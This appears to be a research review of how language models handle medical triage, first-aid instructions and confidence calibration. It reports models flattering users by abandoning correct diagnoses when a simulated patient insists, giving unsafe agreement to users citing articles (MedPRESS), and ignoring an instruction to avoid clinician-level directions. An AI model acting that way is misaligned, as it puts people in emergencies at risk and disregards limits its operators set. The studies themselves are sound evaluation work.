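The classifier scored between 0.95 and 1.00 at the patient's description, regardless of the answer format that followed. At the last position before the answer, it scored about 0.87 in the smaller Gemma, 0.80 to 0.84 in the larger one, and no better than guessing in Qwen. The models had therefore encoded how urgent the case was, but that information was weaker, or at least harder to read out, just before the answer.

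This fits the asthma answer, in which the model named the danger and then answered C. It is only a correlation, though, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues altered the internal features linked to the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. Forcing a letter answer lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 55.0% in the smaller Gemma model but raised it from 71.7% to 81.7% in the larger one. Much of the smaller model's drop came from which letter stood for which option, because reshuffling the letters raised its average accuracy to 69.8%. If larger models work in a similar way, which nobody has shown, teaching them more medicine would not fix this kind of error.

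### When someone suggests the answer

Anchoring means giving too much weight to a suggestion that comes with the question. A bystander can easily pass one on unintentionally, for instance by typing that the patient's wife says he often gets these turns. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, the model's rating shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without one (3.3%).

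The remarks had a real but limited effect. Some were false alarms rather than false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 shifts went towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In cases with a single right answer, the remarks had no significant effect. So another person's opinion can change a model's recommendation in a close call, but the study gives no good evidence that it can make a model miss an obvious emergency.

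Some models may be more easily swayed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the two emergency scenarios without measurements in all 16 variations. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did so in only 7 variations for asthma and 9 for ketoacidosis. Claude Opus's answers varied most when the prompt contained someone else's opinion.

A responder may also argue with the model. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated patient who insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any new symptom. Across nine models and 1,391 cases, the models adopted the wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right one. The two most recent commercial models adopted plausible alternatives less often, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

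When the simulated patient expressed mild doubt and named no other illness, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. Some of those first diagnoses were wrong, so not every change did harm. But on the exam-style cases, three turns of insisting on a plausible wrong diagnosis lowered the models' accuracy by between 11 and 32 percentage points. A responder who writes "are you sure? I don't think it's that" can apparently cause a model to abandon a correct answer.

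Manoranjan and colleagues measured diagnosis rather than urgency. A model that switches its diagnosis from one dangerous condition to another would hopefully still recommend an ambulance. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the models easier to sway.

*MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated patients press a model over several turns, comes closer to triage because some of them resist seeking care. At the turn where users cited an article, a video or a post, the models' rate of unsafe agreement reached 73.4%. Many of the unsafe answers included a warning but still told the user they could wait. Someone looking for a reason not to call an ambulance would find one in such an answer. *When helpfulness backfires* reports a similar weakness with plainly illogical medical requests, and warns that models are probably even less able to resist requests whose mistakes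 are harder to spot.

### Newer measurements

The best recent figures on urgency come from a test on breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026. Two thirds of the questions came from real patient enquiries, and fifty described emergencies. The models answered in ordinary prose instead of having to choose a lettered option, and respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which model had written them.

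| 50 high-risk questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of urgency | 84% | 72% | 62% |
| Under-triaged | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| All essential warning signs named | 88% | 78% | 68% |

These rates are much better than 52%, but the cases, models and scoring all differ, so the comparison cannot show progress over time. With only 50 questions, the true rate behind the 8% figure could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%.

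The high-risk figures also do not fully add up. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable level in 42 of the 50 cases and under-triaged four, leaving four unexplained. Those four cannot be over-triage, because the cases were already at the top level, and ChatGPT-5.5 left out a recommendation only twice in all 150 questions. At least two answers are therefore unaccounted for, and the other two models have similar gaps. The share of acceptable answers is a safer measure. Across the three models, between 16% and 38% of emergencies did not get an acceptable answer.

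Xiao and colleagues also asked every question a second time. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically equivalent advice in 94.0% of answer pairs and Grok 4.1 in 84.7%. In 1% to 5% of pairs, depending on the model, the two answers differed seriously in urgency.

Advice can be consistent and still be wrong. In the Japanese audit *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) ran gpt-4o-mini repeatedly on red-flag cases that included a sudden severe headache, swelling of the lips with throat discomfort, and bleeding that would not stop. With the usual randomness in choosing tokens, repeated runs agreed on an action 44% of the time. With almost no randomness, they agreed 91% of the time, and every main recommendation was still too mild. For the headache, lip swelling, and bleeding cases, the most common recommendation was self-care, and the answers often put the word "immediately"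 beside it.

That failure rate is little evidence about current products, because the audit used a small, old model and only six red-flag scenarios. The audit also prompted the model to behave like a layperson rather than a clinician, so the output may partly reflect what the model predicts an ordinary person would do. These limits don't affect the point about repeatability: getting the same reply from a chatbot twice is weak reassurance.

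Chatbots did better than a symptom checker in a small British comparison. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave ten vignettes to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the National Health Service's online symptom checker. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to the emergency department. The symptom checker missed one, a sudden, dangerous rise in eye pressure, and offered a call from a nurse instead. Five cases are weak evidence, since a model that misses 45% of emergencies would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

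Brown also scored conditional advice in the opposite way to the judges in the Australian reply, counting the most urgent action when an answer offered several. "Be seen today, or go to the emergency department if it gets worse" would probably be a success under Brown's rule and a miss under the judges' rule. Under-triage rates from different free-text studies are not really comparable until researchers agree on how to score such answers, or watch what people do after reading them.

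### The threshold for calling for help

A triage recommendation combines an estimate of how likely an emergency is with a judgment about which mistake is worse. If C_under measures how bad a missed emergency is and C_over measures how bad a needless call is, the rule given earlier puts the escalation threshold at C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under). The threshold falls quickly as C_under increases.

| A missed emergency is as bad as | Call when the chance of an emergency is above |
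|---|---|
| 1 needless call | 50% |
| 5 needless calls | 17% |
| 10 needless calls | 9% |
| 50 needless calls | 2% |
| 100 needless calls | 1% |

At 50 to 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. A bystander who is seriously wondering whether to call has probably already passed it.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used this formula to work out which trade-off models make when nobody specifies one. Using the cases from the ChatGPT Health study, they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. A model that recommends emergency care whenever its own estimate exceeds 9% behaves as if missing an emergency were ten times as bad as a needless visit.

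ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and unnecessarily sent in about 10% of the other patients. The other models caught 94% to 100%, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. All of them ranked cases by risk well, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 on the same kind of scale as the classifier above. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference for avoiding needless visits rather than an inability to recognise danger.

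Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice and 50 of them have an emergency. At ChatGPT Health's rates, 26 emergencies go unrecognised and 95 people make a needless trip. Combining the worst figures for the other models (94% caught, 28% false alarms) gives three missed emergencies and 266 needless trips. The more cautious adviser catches 23 more emergencies but causes 171 more needless trips, or about seven for each additional emergency caught. That seems clearly worthwhile. If only 10 of the 1,000 had an emergency, there would be about 39 extra trips for each additional emergency caught, which is still below 50 but no longer clearly worthwhile for an overstretched service.

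Telling a model which error is worse can improve its judgments of urgency. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in false alarms. A lower threshold alone should have produced more false alarms, so the original decisions were probably inconsistent as well as not cautious enough. Models varied in how well they followed such instructions. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely, two Claude models moved in the right direction but not as far as asked, and GPT-5-mini hardly responded at its lowest reasoning setting. A responder could type such an instruction, but the experiment did not involve lay users.

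This explanation warrants caution for two reasons. First, the emergencies in the main analysis are again the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, so the excellent ranking scores have the same narrow basis as the 52%. The scores were somewhat lower, between 0.88 and 0.94, in a wider set that added textbook emergencies and borderline cases. Second, Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the product, because the version in the original study is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its exact configuration.

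Most of the models' probability estimates were also poorly calibrated, and a 2% threshold is useless if cases that a model rates at 1% turn out to be emergencies 5% of the time. Yamin and colleagues suggest using cases reviewed by local doctors to set the threshold, which can work even when the model's percentages are wrong, as long as it ranks patients correctly. But checking a threshold this low takes many cases. Doctors would need to review about 150 cases below it without finding an emergency to be reasonably confident that the true emergency rate among such cases was under 2%.

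The same trade-off appears with real patients. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, compared nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 on 1,505 children at a hospital in Istanbul in spring 2025, with specialists' ratings as the standard. Nurses identified 37.2% of the 129 critical cases, ChatGPT 4o 82.9% and Grok 3 97.7%. Grok 3 caught so many because it rated a large number of children as critical, and only 37.2% of those it flagged were. The models are old and were given the children's vital signs, which a bystander would not have. The study also excluded children who came by ambulance or with injuries. Still, it shows that trained people under-triage too, in this case more often than either model.

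### Several casualties at once

After a road accident or a building collapse, the responder also has to decide whom to help first. There is little evidence on how well language models support this decision.

Rescue services often use START, a method that sorts casualties into immediate, delayed, minor, and dead or beyond help, using only breathing, circulation and consciousness. In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 written cases with known START categories and tested six models on samples of them. Most of those models are now well out of date. Each model had its own pattern of errors, and some confused "immediate" with "delayed", which in a real incident could delay help for the person who most needs it.

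Hagiwara and colleagues described each casualty separately, in a condition that did not change. Real casualties get worse while the responder is busy with someone else, and the right choice depends on who else is hurt and how many people can help. A model could label each casualty correctly and still give poor advice about whom to help first. The descriptions also included breathing rates and pulse findings, which an untrained person would struggle to collect quickly from several people.

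Automated systems that collect those signs themselves are also far from reliable. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The system, which is not a language model, uses expert-written rules to combine the output of several computer-vision programs. In two field exercises, with 11 and 9 casualties, the rules raised triage accuracy from 14% to 53%, which still left nearly half of the ratings wrong.

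## Wrong, missing and irrelevant first-aid instructions

A model can recognise an emergency, tell the responder to call an ambulance, and still give bad instructions for the minutes before the ambulance arrives. In *ChatGPT, Can You Help Me Save My Child's Life?*, Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues (2023) described 22 emergencies to ChatGPT and GPT-4, mostly in a parent's words. Twenty of the emergencies involved children. The models gave six answers per case, 132 in total. They named the right diagnosis in 94% of the answers but gave correct first-aid advice in only 63%. In 12 of the 22 cases, at least one answer got the first aid wrong.

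### Five kinds of error

Sorting errors in first-aid answers by their effect on the victim is more useful than marking the answers against a checklist, as graders usually do. Two answers with the same mark can differ greatly in the harm they cause.

A wrong instruction makes the victim's condition worse if the responder follows it. In one of Bushuven and colleagues' cases, a 12-year-old boy has eaten peanut cookies, his airway is swelling, and he can speak only single words. Two answers recommended laying him down with his legs raised. That position suits an allergic reaction in which the circulation is failing, but a child who is struggling to breathe should sit up. Wrong instructions also include incorrect emergency numbers, like the one a chatbot gave in the Oxford study.

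Language models can omit steps that a victim needs. West, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, found that GPT-4o's answers omitted naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose, and the instruction to take shelter immediately after a lightning strike. Missing steps are probably the hardest errors for a lay responder to catch, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

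Steps can also come in the wrong order. Yau, Saadat and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, describe answers that recommended a defibrillator without telling anyone to start CPR while waiting for it. Even if every instruction in such an answer is right, the patient goes without chest compressions until the device arrives.

Irrelevant steps do no damage themselves but take up time and attention. Yau and colleagues' examples include loosening the collar of someone with no sign of a blocked airway. A responder reading from a phone has to get through these steps before reaching the one that matters, and cannot easily tell which to skip.

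Finally, some recommended steps require a clinician. For a girl with a dangerously fast heartbeat, two of the six answers in the 2023 child study recommended pressing on the carotid artery in her neck, a technique that Bushuven and colleagues reserve for professionals. When a step needs equipment the responder doesn't have, the main risk is delay, but a responder may attempt a step like this one, which needs only hands.

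### What the tests have found since 2023

In February 2023, a bystander who asked a phone or smart speaker for help with CPR was unlikely to get useful instructions. In *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues (2023) asked Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana eight questions each. Of the 32 replies, 13 were unrelated to CPR, nine suggested calling the emergency services, and only four gave spoken instructions. ChatGPT 3.5 did much better, giving relevant information in all eight of its replies and written instructions in six.

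Even relevant answers were often incomplete. In May 2023, Birkun and Gautam asked Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard 20 times each what to do if someone is not breathing (*Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Chatbots Fail to Generate Guideline-Consistent Content on Resuscitation*, 2023). On average, only about one answer in ten fully met any given item on the study's checklist, and 55% of Bard's answers contained hallucinated guidance.

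The errors may also vary by country. Gendler and colleagues report that, in another study by Birkun and Gautam, Bing's first-aid advice for a heart attack contained incorrect guidance in 5 of 20 answers for the United States, 5 of 20 for the Gambia and 9 of 20 for India. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a chatbot tested in one country performs the same in another.

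Yau and colleagues tested four free chatbots on ten common complaints in November 2023 and had five emergency physicians grade the answers. The share of ratings that flagged dangerous information ranged from 5% for a bad cold to 35% for a bad sore throat and for bad back pain. One answer about chest pain recommended CPR if the person "is having a heart attack". Most people having a heart attack are awake, so a responder who took this literally could give chest compressions to a conscious person.

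Two studies from 2025 tested somewhat newer models. In one, West and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five cases, three times each: a drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite. Both models recognised every emergency and identified when to call for professional help. Claude scored the maximum of 2.0 for first-aid accuracy, and GPT-4o scored 1.5. This comparison deserves little weight, because one researcher did all the scoring and the team had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft the cases. The omission of naloxone from advice on the opioid overdose is more informative, because opioid advice was also poor in the 2023 child study, where only one of six answers was correct.

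Kular and Kumar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies*, asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 13 questions about life support for children. Only 3 of the 52 answers fully matched the American Heart Association's 2020 guidelines. The worst error was an adrenaline dose of 1 mg per kilogram, a hundred times the correct 0.01 mg. However, a bystander would not be injecting adrenaline into a vein.

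The models would serve a parent better than the figure of 3 in 52 suggests. Several of the questions were about hospital procedure or teams of professionals, and most of the imperfect answers were only superficial. Kular and Kumar also classed GPT-4o mini's statement that untrained bystanders may give compressions without rescue breaths as a hallucination, although this is standard advice for people who can't or won't give breaths.

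*Generative artificial intelligence as a source of advice on resuscitation* (Birkun, 2025) is the broadest summary of this work, a scoping review of 19 studies published up to 2025. Seventeen tested written answers, one a voice conversation and one generated video.

| Fault in the advice | Share of the 19 studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Any flaw | 89.5% |
| Incomplete instructions | 57.9% |
| Inaccurate instructions | 57.9% |
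| Superfluous guidance, irrelevant or potentially harmful | 36.8% |
| No answer to what was asked | 15.8% |

These rates are percentages of studies rather than individual answers. A study that found one bad answer in a hundred counts the same as one in which every answer was bad, and the review includes some studies where every answer was bad. Responders therefore can't use the rates to estimate how likely the next answer is to be wrong. Superfluous guidance may also be more common than 36.8% suggests, because checking answers against a list of required steps doesn't detect extra ones.

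The review is also limited because the studies used very different methods, all the models they tested are now at least a year old, and Birkun led four of the studies. Birkun's role matters less than it might, since 17 of the 19 studies reported flaws and other people led at least 13 of those 17. The review is good evidence that faulty first-aid advice was widespread up to 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how common such advice is today.

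### The heart-attack study of 2026

The most current test is *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* (Lv, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which put 25 questions about heart attacks to ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two cardiologists graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Cardiologists' verdict | ChatGPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | All |
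|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 | 20 | 19 | 56 |
| Incomplete | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Potentially harmful | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Four of the 75 answers, about 5%, were harmful. Lv and colleagues report that the harmful content appeared specifically in answers about emergency first aid, and only three of the 25 questions were about what to do during a suspected heart attack. If all four harmful answers came from those three questions, the rate for the questions that matter to a first responder was 4 in 9.

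The problem with these answers was that the models added irrelevant instructions for severe bleeding, spinal injuries, choking and allergic reactions, including abdominal thrusts and adrenaline injectors. Someone with a heart attack needs an ambulance and rest, and Lv and colleagues worry that the extra instructions would distract from both.

The wording of one question may explain much of this. As printed, one of the three questions asks what first aid a family member or bystander can give while waiting for an ambulance, and does not mention a heart attack. Lv and colleagues report that they submitted the questions word for word, each in a new chat. A model given only that sentence had no information about the patient's condition, so a general list covering bleeding and choking would be a sensible reply. However, Lv and colleagues also write that they applied the keyword "heart attack" to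 every question, so it is unclear what text the models received.

Even if the question's wording caused harmful answers, it can explain at most three of the four, because each model answered that question once. The wording also resembles what a panicking person might type. A better reply would have begun by asking what had happened.

The errors outside first aid were milder. Several answers said that aspirin dissolves a clot, when it actually helps to stop the clot from growing, but a responder who believed this would still give the right tablet.

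### What physicians found in 888 ordinary answers

Some of the worst errors appear in answers to routine health questions, which are more common than questions about emergencies. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines about their own health, pregnancy or children. They put each question to four chatbots in late 2024, and physicians graded the 888 answers.

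The physicians judged an answer problematic if it fell below the standard of a specialist replying in writing. This applied to 21.6% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama. The share in the stricter category of unsafe answers, which could harm a patient who acted on them, ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

Some of the unsafe answers concerned problems that a parent deals with alone. For modelling dough in a child's ear, GPT-4o recommended gently shaking the child's head, which could injure a baby's brain, and Llama recommended tweezers, which could pierce the eardrum. Several answers recommended giving water to babies, which can be fatal. When asked about a swallowed penny, GPT-4o did not ask whether the object might have been something else, such as a button battery, which can look like a coin and needs urgent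 removal.

All four chatbots gave problematic answers on how to treat hypothermia, one of nine questions on which every chatbot failed. If their failures had been unrelated, one would expect only about two such questions. The overlap was still modest, so a second chatbot would often have given an acceptable answer where the first did not, but a layperson who gets two different answers does not know which to follow.

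The study has limits as a guide to first aid. Only one physician graded the answers to each question, nobody tested how often physicians themselves would give unsafe written answers, and the models are at least two generations old. The most common fault, failing to ask about the patient's circumstances, is partly a result of the design, because each chatbot got only one message. However, the physicians marked an answer down for this only when failing to ask made the answer itself problematic.

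### Treatments only a clinician can give

The fullest evidence on clinician-only treatments comes from a study about regulation, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024). In the United States, software that gives a clinician specific directions in an emergency generally counts as a medical device and needs authorisation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 and Llama 3 not to give such directions, then presented each model with five emergencies, five times each: cardiac arrest, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), anaphylaxis, stroke and an opioid overdose. GPT-4 still gave specific diagnoses or treatments in every response, and Llama 3 did so in 52%.

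Weissman and colleagues sorted the recommendations by who could carry them out. In the sepsis case, Llama 3 recommended oxygen and intravenous fluids, while GPT-4 recommended intravenous antibiotics and draining fluid from the abdomen with a needle. In the cardiac case, Llama 3 recommended inserting an intravenous line and recording the heart's electrical activity. For the other three emergencies, they listed only steps a bystander could carry out, such as giving naloxone for the overdose.

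The study shows that in an emergency a model may not follow an instruction to stay within limits, and a developer who wants a model to give only bystander-level advice would face the same problem. The study is not evidence that chatbots tell bystanders to set up a drip, because the prompt placed the model in a physician's office and the follow-up message came from someone claiming to be an intern. A model that takes its user for a doctor should mention intravenous fluids.

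In the Penn LDI interview *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman suggests that models might be useful to bystanders for this reason, and that regulators should treat the two groups of users differently. That seems right, but some of the bystander-level advice was also poor. For anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose, Llama 3's listed recommendation is to give aspirin. Weissman and colleagues describe all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept because aspirin can worsen strokes caused by bleeding and does nothing for an overdose.

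The 2023 child study provides better evidence on lay users because the person asking was plainly a parent. Professional techniques appeared in 3 of the 22 cases.

### Questions that come partway through

Most of these tests require the model to give a complete set of instructions at the start. A responder who is already treating someone asks smaller questions, such as whether a bandage is tight enough, and a model can get these wrong even when it has been given the correct procedure.

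*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 73 skin-cancer patients practised dressing a mock wound in 14 steps, helped by a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. The team then put the patients' 171 questions to seven language models. The models' average error rate was 68% when they had only the conversation so far, 63% when they also had the whole procedure, and 55% when a care handout was added.

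Adding the procedure also made the models jump ahead more often. With it, 35 answers newly brought in a later step before the patient had finished the current one, while only seven answers stopped doing so. Six of the seven models showed this pattern. When one patient asked whether to throw away the old gauze, the model went straight on to washing the wound. The procedure lists the steps in order but doesn't show which step the patient has reached.

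About 42% of the questions that needed an answer depended on something the procedure could not contain, such as what the patient was holding. When asked whether a packet was the Vaseline, one model replied that it appeared to be, although it could not see the packet. The medical experts on the team instead described what the right packet looks like so that the patient could check. Bali and colleagues instructed six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to avoid these mistakes, but the average error rate was still 47.5%.

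The patients were calm, mostly in their seventies and practising on a fake wound, and GPT-4o did most of the grading, so the error rates may not carry over to emergencies. The mechanism behind the errors probably does carry over, because a text-only model has no more information about a stranger's arm than it had about the packet. An expert-checked procedure doesn't fully solve the problem either, since *HandsOnAid* (2026), an offline first-aid assistant, scored only 2.51 out of 5.

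### The right answer depends on the guideline

Graders can disagree about whether an instruction is an error. National resuscitation councils draw on the same international evidence, which the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) reviews in full every five years, most recently in *FA 2025 COSTR Full Chapter* (2025). Where ILCOR has not reviewed a topic, the European Resuscitation Council's writing group relies on other reviews, single studies or its members' consensus, so even careful councils can give different instructions.

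First-aid guidelines differ most clearly on choking. For an adult or child who can no longer cough effectively, European guidelines recommend repeated cycles of up to five back blows followed by up to five abdominal thrusts (the Heimlich manoeuvre). The Australian and New Zealand committee recommends back blows followed by chest thrusts, and avoids abdominal thrusts because they can injure internal organs. The American Heart Association long taught abdominal thrusts alone, but in October 2025 it switched to cycles of five back blows and five abdominal thrusts. For babies under one, all three recommend back blows and chest thrusts.

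| Answer for a choking adult | Australia and New Zealand | Europe | American Heart Association, 2020 | American Heart Association, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back blows, then chest thrusts | Matches | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Back blows, then abdominal thrusts | Differs | Matches | Differs | Matches |
| Abdominal thrusts alone | Differs | Differs | Matches | Differs |

No answer in the table matches every column, and this affects published results. In Bushuven and colleagues' choking case, a two-year-old has inhaled a toy brick, and the expected answer was the Heimlich manoeuvre. The models did badly because they mostly recommended the treatment for infants. If that meant back blows and chest thrusts, an Australian instructor would have accepted the sequence, but not holding a two-year-old like a baby to do it.

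In Kular and Kumar's study, the only model answers that fully matched the American Heart Association's 2020 guidelines were about choking. For a child over one, an answer that matched those guidelines would presumably have left out back blows, which the association added less than three months after the paper appeared. Models can also give advice that is already out of date. Three of the four sets of answers in the study gave a rate of rescue breaths for children that the 2020 guidelines had replaced.

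The differences in the table matter less to the person choking than they appear to. Any of the three sequences may clear the airway, and hesitating over which to use is worse than using another country's version. A model that has the responder's location should follow the local guideline, mainly because the dispatcher will be giving the same instructions.

Graders in the same country can also contradict each other. Kular and Kumar marked it as an error when a model told lay rescuers to check for a pulse before CPR, because American guidelines tell them not to. In an earlier study by Yau and colleagues, physicians who also used American sources listed starting CPR without a pulse check as dangerous advice. Kular and Kumar are right about lay responders, because untrained people are bad at finding a pulse and looking for one delays compressions, so some of the advice listed as dangerous in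 the earlier study was correct.

The 2023 child study contains a similar problem. In one case, a boy has cut his wrist, blood spurts with each heartbeat, and he no longer responds. The case description lists a tourniquet as the first aid he needs, but the scoring list includes it among the things a model should not recommend. Apparently for this reason, five of the six answers were counted as professional-only advice. Without this case, the number of cases with such advice falls from three to two.

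### A forearm that keeps bleeding

Suppose a man has cut his forearm by putting his arm through a window. A colleague has been pressing a folded cloth hard against the cut for several minutes, but blood is still running out from under it. When direct pressure has not controlled life-threatening bleeding from a limb, standard first-aid teaching is broadly as follows.

1. Keep pressing, and call the emergency number on speaker or have someone else call.
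2. Put a manufactured tourniquet around the arm about 5 to 7 cm above the wound, and never over a joint.
3. Tighten it until the bleeding stops, even though this hurts a lot.
4. Note the time and leave the tourniquet on until a health professional takes over.
5. If there is no tourniquet, go on pressing directly on the wound, with a clot-promoting dressing if one is available. European guidelines reserve improvised tourniquets for people trained to make them.

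Each kind of error would change this differently.

| Error | What the answer might contain | What happens to the man |
|---|---|---|
| False step | Loosen the tourniquet every few minutes to let blood through | The bleeding starts again each time |
| Missing step | Keep applying firm pressure, with no mention of a tourniquet | He goes on bleeding, although the responder does everything the answer asks |
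| Wrong order | Let go of the wound to look for a tourniquet, then resume pressing | He bleeds freely during the search |
| Irrelevant step | Check for choking and ask about allergies | He bleeds while the responder reads |
| Clinician-only step | Give intravenous fluids or a drug that helps blood to clot | Nothing useful, unless the responder wastes time trying |

Some errors in first-aid instructions do far more harm than others. If a casualty is losing 100 ml of blood a minute, he loses 50 ml while the responder spends 30 seconds reading an irrelevant paragraph. If the answer never mentions the tourniquet hanging on the wall, he loses a litre, about a fifth of an adult's blood, in the ten minutes before the ambulance arrives. A checklist that deducts one point per error would give both answers the same score.

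## Overconfident answers and the responder's reliance on them

An answer that leaves out a necessary tourniquet can sound just as sure as one that includes it. A responder who doesn't know the procedure has little besides that tone to judge the answer by. In most of the available tests, models don't sound less sure when they are more likely to be wrong, and laypeople catch only some of the errors.

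### Wording, stated confidence and accuracy

How sure an answer sounds depends on its wording, so "press hard on the wound" sounds surer than "you could try pressing on it". A model will also state its confidence as a number, such as 90%, if asked. Accuracy is the share of such answers that are right, and nobody can determine it from a single reply.

A model's stated confidence is generated text like the rest of its reply, and it can differ widely from the probability the model computed when it chose its answer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *When Confidence Fails*, using exam questions with the correct option removed. A small version of Llama 3 stated an average confidence of 97.0%, while the probability it had computed for the option it picked averaged 28.0%.

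Most people who ask a chatbot for help presumably don't ask for a numerical confidence estimate, so they can judge its confidence only from the wording. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) summarises an audit in which Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five popular chatbots in February 2025. They judged half of the 250 answers problematic, meaning that a layperson who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or end up with an ineffective treatment. The chatbots worded their answers with consistent certainty and few caveats. If nearly every answer sounds sure, readers can't tell from the tone which ones are problematic.

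The 50% figure probably overstates the error rate for ordinary questions. Tiller and colleagues chose topics already prone to misinformation, such as stem cells and athletic performance, and wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. None of the topics was first aid. These choices seem to affect the finding about tone less, though the chatbots are now nearly two years old.

### How researchers measure calibration

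To measure calibration, researchers ask a model for a confidence with each answer and sort the answers into bands, usually ten of equal width. In each band they compare the average stated confidence with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many answers each band holds:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

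Suppose a model answers 100 first-aid questions, and its answers fall into three bands.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points | 9.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 55% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 15 points | 1.5 |

The calibration error is 9.0 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 12 percentage points. Subtracting overall accuracy (76%) from average confidence (85%) gives only 9 points, because the model's underconfidence in the lowest band offsets part of its overconfidence in the others. The most worrying answers are the 12 wrong ones in the top row, which the model gave with a stated confidence of 95%.

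To be useful, a model's confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. A low calibration error does not guarantee this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach zero calibration error by stating its overall accuracy every time. In the example, the model would attach "76%" to all 100 answers, which would be accurate on average but would not help anyone find the 24 wrong ones.

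*Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two small models on medical questions with images and found that their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance when a question needed several steps of clinical reasoning. There is also no agreed standard for how much calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is tolerable. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025) notes that neither the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models nor the leading publications recommend a maximum.

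### What models do when they do not know

Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, then repeated the questions with the correct option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". In the table, high confidence means above 80%.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (points) | Wrong with high confidence | Chose "insufficient information" once the right option was gone |
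|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 4.0 | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 11.9 | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 19.3 | 24.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 17.1 | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 48.9 | 49.8% | 23.8% |

(For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the calibration error is slightly smaller than the difference between confidence and accuracy. The formula does not allow this, so small differences in that column mean little.)

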